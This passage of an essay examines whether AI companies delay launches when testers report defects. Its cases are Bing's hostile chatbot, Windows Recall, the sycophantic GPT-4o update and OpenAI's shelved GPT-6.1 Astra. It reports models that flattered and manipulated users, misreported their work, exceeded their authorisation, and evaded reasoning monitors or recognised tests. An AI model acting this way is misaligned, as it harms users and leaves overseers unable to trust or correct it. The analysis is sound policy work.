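The number of known flaws kept growing as more people looked. Bitdoze's *OpenClaw Security Guide* reports 300 security advisories published in four waves since February, 153 of them high-severity. The project also introduced safer default settings and a system for checking skills. A company would hope to do this work before a launch, but OpenClaw's developers did it while the public was already using the agent.

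A limited test would have caught only some of these problems. Tenable reports that researchers found many users had misconfigured the agent and left its control panel open. A few hundred ordinary testers would probably have made the same mistake, and a scan of their machines would have revealed it. The one-click flaw took a specialist to find. The malicious skills would not have appeared in a small test, because there would have been too few users to steal from. That risk was foreseeable without a test, though, since, as Adversa AI points out, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill.

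## Do companies delay a launch when testers report a defect?

A beta protects the public only if its findings can change or stop the launch. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023 after a test user had complained of hostile replies, and OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 although some expert testers had doubts. Microsoft postponed its Recall feature in 2024 because outside researchers had criticised it in public, and OpenAI shelved the model GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because its own tests had caught faults. Neither of those warnings came from beta testers. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that companies give less weight to a tester's complaint than to bad publicity or a bad test score.

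### From a tester's report to a decision

Before a defect can delay a launch, a tester has to notice and report it, and someone at the company has to believe the report and decide how serious the defect is. Someone with enough authority then has to choose between launching, changing the product and waiting. If engineers repair the defect, someone has to check that the repair works.

A report can fail at any of these points. Testers notice and report only some of what goes wrong. OpenAI declined the University of Washington researchers' report on agentic browsers because it didn't include a complete attack. Meta lowered its severity rating for a flaw in Muse, and Perplexity's first repair of Comet was incomplete. If each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of defects pass all six. Recruiting more testers improves only the first two steps.

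Deciding whether to delay a launch is hard even for a conscientious manager. A tester can describe what happened to her, but not how often it will happen to other users. The manager has to weigh her report against a launch date, and usually against charts showing that the product is doing well.

### Bing's hostile replies

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It also told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.

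Microsoft had been testing the Bing chatbot in India and elsewhere under the name Sydney. In November 2022, a user complained on the company's public support forum that the chatbot had become rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that this was useless and that nobody would listen. The complaint became widely known only after the launch. Microsoft hasn't said whether anyone responsible for Bing read it, so we can't tell if the report got lost or if someone read it and thought it unimportant.

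After the launch, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab. He may have been right about the lab, but an outside tester had already reported the behaviour in November. On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges each because long ones could confuse the model. Microsoft could probably have had this crude measure ready for the launch if it had taken the November complaint seriously.

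### Recall's postponement

Windows Recall takes frequent screenshots of a user's activity so the user can later search for things they saw. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of computers and planned to give every buyer a preview on 18 June. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont then pointed out that an attacker could steal a user's entire history with a few lines of code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024).

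Microsoft first responded to criticism of Recall, a feature that records nearly everything on the screen, by making it opt-in and adding protections. The criticism continued, and on 13 June, five days before the planned release, the company postponed the release. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. The company said this would use the testers' expertise, and that it typically collects their feedback before making a feature more widely available. Microsoft had therefore planned to release Recall without a stage of testing it normally uses.

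Microsoft (2024) later promised the test version of Recall for October. Insiders got it in late November, and the general release followed in April 2025, ten months after the original date. By then Recall encrypted its records and users had to prove their identity before opening them, which dealt with much of the original criticism.

Later tests found a different problem, in Recall's filter for sensitive information. In December 2024 the website Tom's Hardware tried Recall with the filter switched on. The filter recognised the payment pages of two online shops, but Recall still saved a credit card number typed into a text editor and a social security number entered in a loan application. Finding these failures took no special skill, since the tester only had to type things people ordinarily type. The Register still found gaps in the filter in August 2025, after the general release. Microsoft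 had postponed Recall because of how it stored screenshots, but it released Recall with a filter that still missed some sensitive information.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of its wrong decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI reported that the model flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health or lead them to rely on the chatbot emotionally.

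Before the release, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence:

- Automated evaluations of abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
- Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.
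- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded positively. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the judgment of people who had spent time with the model.

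The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. More participants would have made the favourable result more precise but no more relevant to safety. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

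The experts' doubts look more decisive in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers find an update slightly off and nothing bad follows. If they feel that way about most updates, their doubts are weak evidence. But the company could have treated those doubts as a reason to investigate for another week. A delay would have done little harm, because nobody was waiting for an update that OpenAI had considered too subtle to announce.

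OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then, people could already have followed the new version's advice.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even without exact measurements and even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to introduce, "in some cases", an alpha phase in which interested users could try a model before launch and give direct feedback.

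OpenAI kept at least its promise about tests, since its August 2025 report on GPT-5 included measurements of sycophancy. It's unclear whether the alpha phase ever took place. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in 2026, it planned to continue testing with partners before releasing the model more widely. That is a limited release, but the company chose those partners, and it had described an alpha phase with volunteers. The promise of an alpha phase is also difficult to break because it applied only "in some cases".

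### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do, without checking with the user.

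Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which neither Jain nor the press identified. The decision to cancel the launch became public at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

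The decision was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a start-up with one product. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers had something to use. OpenAI could also keep most of the work. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to use the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problem and train the model to behave correctly. A launch that went wrong that autumn would also have been very damaging, because OpenAI was already under heavy pressure. Its agents had broken into outside systems, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight.

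The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived about seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents it as the result of a delay to establish stronger safeguards. Some evidence suggests that the way the model handles its authority has changed. OpenAI warns developers that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

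The evidence on honest reporting is less reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders compare the two or judge how strict its release standard is.

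Checking whether a defect has been fixed is also becoming harder. According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a good result doesn't show that the defect is gone.

A company can also respond to a warning by changing the launch instead of cancelling it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests after finding that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI then released the model but limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

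### Why companies launch anyway

Launch dates are hard to move when other plans depend on them. Microsoft planned to release Recall on the day the new computers went on sale. Postponing the computers would have hurt Microsoft and the manufacturers far more than postponing Recall, which Microsoft could leave out. Meta's security teams, by contrast, worked nights and weekends on the most important boundary in its Muse agent, and Meta still released the agent on 8 September. A developer that wants to be able to delay a risky feature should design the rest of the product to work without it.

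Competition makes a delay more damaging to a company. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, just days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At such times, everyone in the company can see how another month of testing would hurt the business, while the accident it might prevent is only a possibility.

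Confidentiality terms make it easier for companies to ignore testers. In November 2024 a group of artists leaked access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which they were testing before its release. They objected to finding bugs without pay and to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers had no obligation to give feedback. Beaumont's public criticism got Microsoft to act in less than two weeks, but a tester under such terms can't easily criticize a product in public.

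Companies have a good reason to keep a flaw secret until they have repaired it, because criminals could learn of it from published reports and exploit it. But that only justifies delaying publication, not preventing it permanently. Security researchers often give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw. Beta agreements could let testers do the same, which would give the company time to repair the flaw and a reason to do so promptly.

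A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to fix its product, but a tester's written warning may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the defect, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer phone calls to written reports. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy by itself. Someone whose AI agent books an unwanted holiday or leaks her email would have to rely on other laws.

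### Do companies already have reason enough?

Some economists doubt that companies need much more pressure. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, argues that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set standards for many products. It argues that lawsuits therefore add less safety than people assume, at great expense. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 fits this view, since no law required it to withhold a model for giving poor accounts of its work. Recall also fits, because complaints alone forced the change.

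The argument depends on customers learning which products are dangerous. They learned about Recall because a researcher could examine it and publish what he found. The victims of an unnoticed prompt injection may never find out, so a company's reputation will probably suffer more reliably from a rude agent than from one that leaks data. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when market forces are weak.

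Even a fully informed company may launch with a known defect, because it doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose that a month's delay would cost it $50 million and would remove a 40% chance of an accident causing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $80 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if refunds, lawsuits and lost customers would make the company pay only half the damage, its expected loss from launching is $40 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. The gap between the total damage and what the company pays is widest when the victims aren't customers.

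### What written launch criteria would contain

Whether a company delays a launch depends largely on whether testers must show that the product is unsafe or the people who want to launch must show that it is safe. Fortune quotes Brundage's complaint that OpenAI was setting up "a burden of proof" against people who raise concerns about a release. The GPT-4o testers faced that burden, because they could stop the update only by persuading others to disregard good metrics. Written criteria can put the burden on the people who want to launch, provided the company adopts them before it sees the results.

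For the email agent from the earlier examples, such a document might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Subject | Condition for wide release |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Paid attackers who can adapt their methods get ten attempts in each of 300 varied scenarios and succeed in none |
| Open flaws | No unrepaired flaw in the two highest severity levels; nobody on the product team can lower a rating |
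| Accidents | No unexplained payment or message without approval in the last 300,000 tasks, all with the final version |
| Repairs | Someone other than the engineer who made the repair has tried to get around it |
| Testers' doubts | A named person has investigated each serious doubt and answered it in writing |
| Authority | The head of safety can stop the launch, and only the chief executive can overrule that decision, in writing |
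| Emergency | Staff have shown that they can switch off any connected service within an hour |

By the rule of three, 300 scenarios without a successful attack would put the rate of vulnerable scenarios below 1%, if the scenarios are independent and resemble those that real attackers would use. An agent with weaknesses in 0.5% of scenarios would meet the 1% limit but still fail the test 78% of the time, and one with weaknesses in 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A company could instead allow a few successful attacks in a larger test, but it should choose the number beforehand, because after a failed test someone can always argue that the successful attack wasn't realistic.

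Anthropic wanted the attack success rate for Claude for Chrome to be much closer to zero before a wide release. Because that standard didn't include a specific number, outsiders can't tell whether the product met it when Anthropic later widened access, though that decision may have been sensible.

Numerical criteria only cover dangers that someone thought of, and a list written in early 2025 might not have included sycophancy, so the table also gives weight to testers' doubts. Requiring an answer to each doubt takes little effort, and it would have forced OpenAI to work out, before the public found out, what its experts had noticed. Letting any doubt block the launch would go too far, since one nervous tester could hold up a product forever.

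A company can still abandon its launch criteria when they become inconvenient. Publishing them makes this harder, especially if the company also publishes the test results and any decision to overrule the head of safety. It would have to keep some details of the attacks secret until engineers fix the flaws, but a criminal could learn almost nothing from the thresholds.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

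European law will soon impose a few such criteria. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the European Union. It covers browsers, extensions and phone apps, and the remote processing their makers provide for them. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website. Most of its rules apply from 11 December 2027.

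Article 4 lets a company offer unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements, but only for as long as testing needs. The company must clearly state that the software doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. Under the regulation's introductory text, the company should also assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as possible and not force users to upgrade to a test version. There is no limit on the number of testers. But a company whose customers rely on a "beta" for everyday payments for years could have trouble arguing that it is only a test.

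The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products that were already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The duty requires reliable evidence of malicious use, so a researcher's demonstration alone, such as EchoLeak, wouldn't trigger it. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, with the final report due a month after the fuller notification.

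From December 2027, manufacturers must also release their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", in light of a risk assessment. The fine for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule is clear enough for a broken login check, but less clear for a language model's general tendency to obey hostile text. If regulators decide that this tendency counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, a developer that knows one attack in a hundred still works may be unable to launch its agent in Europe without first restricting what the agent can do.
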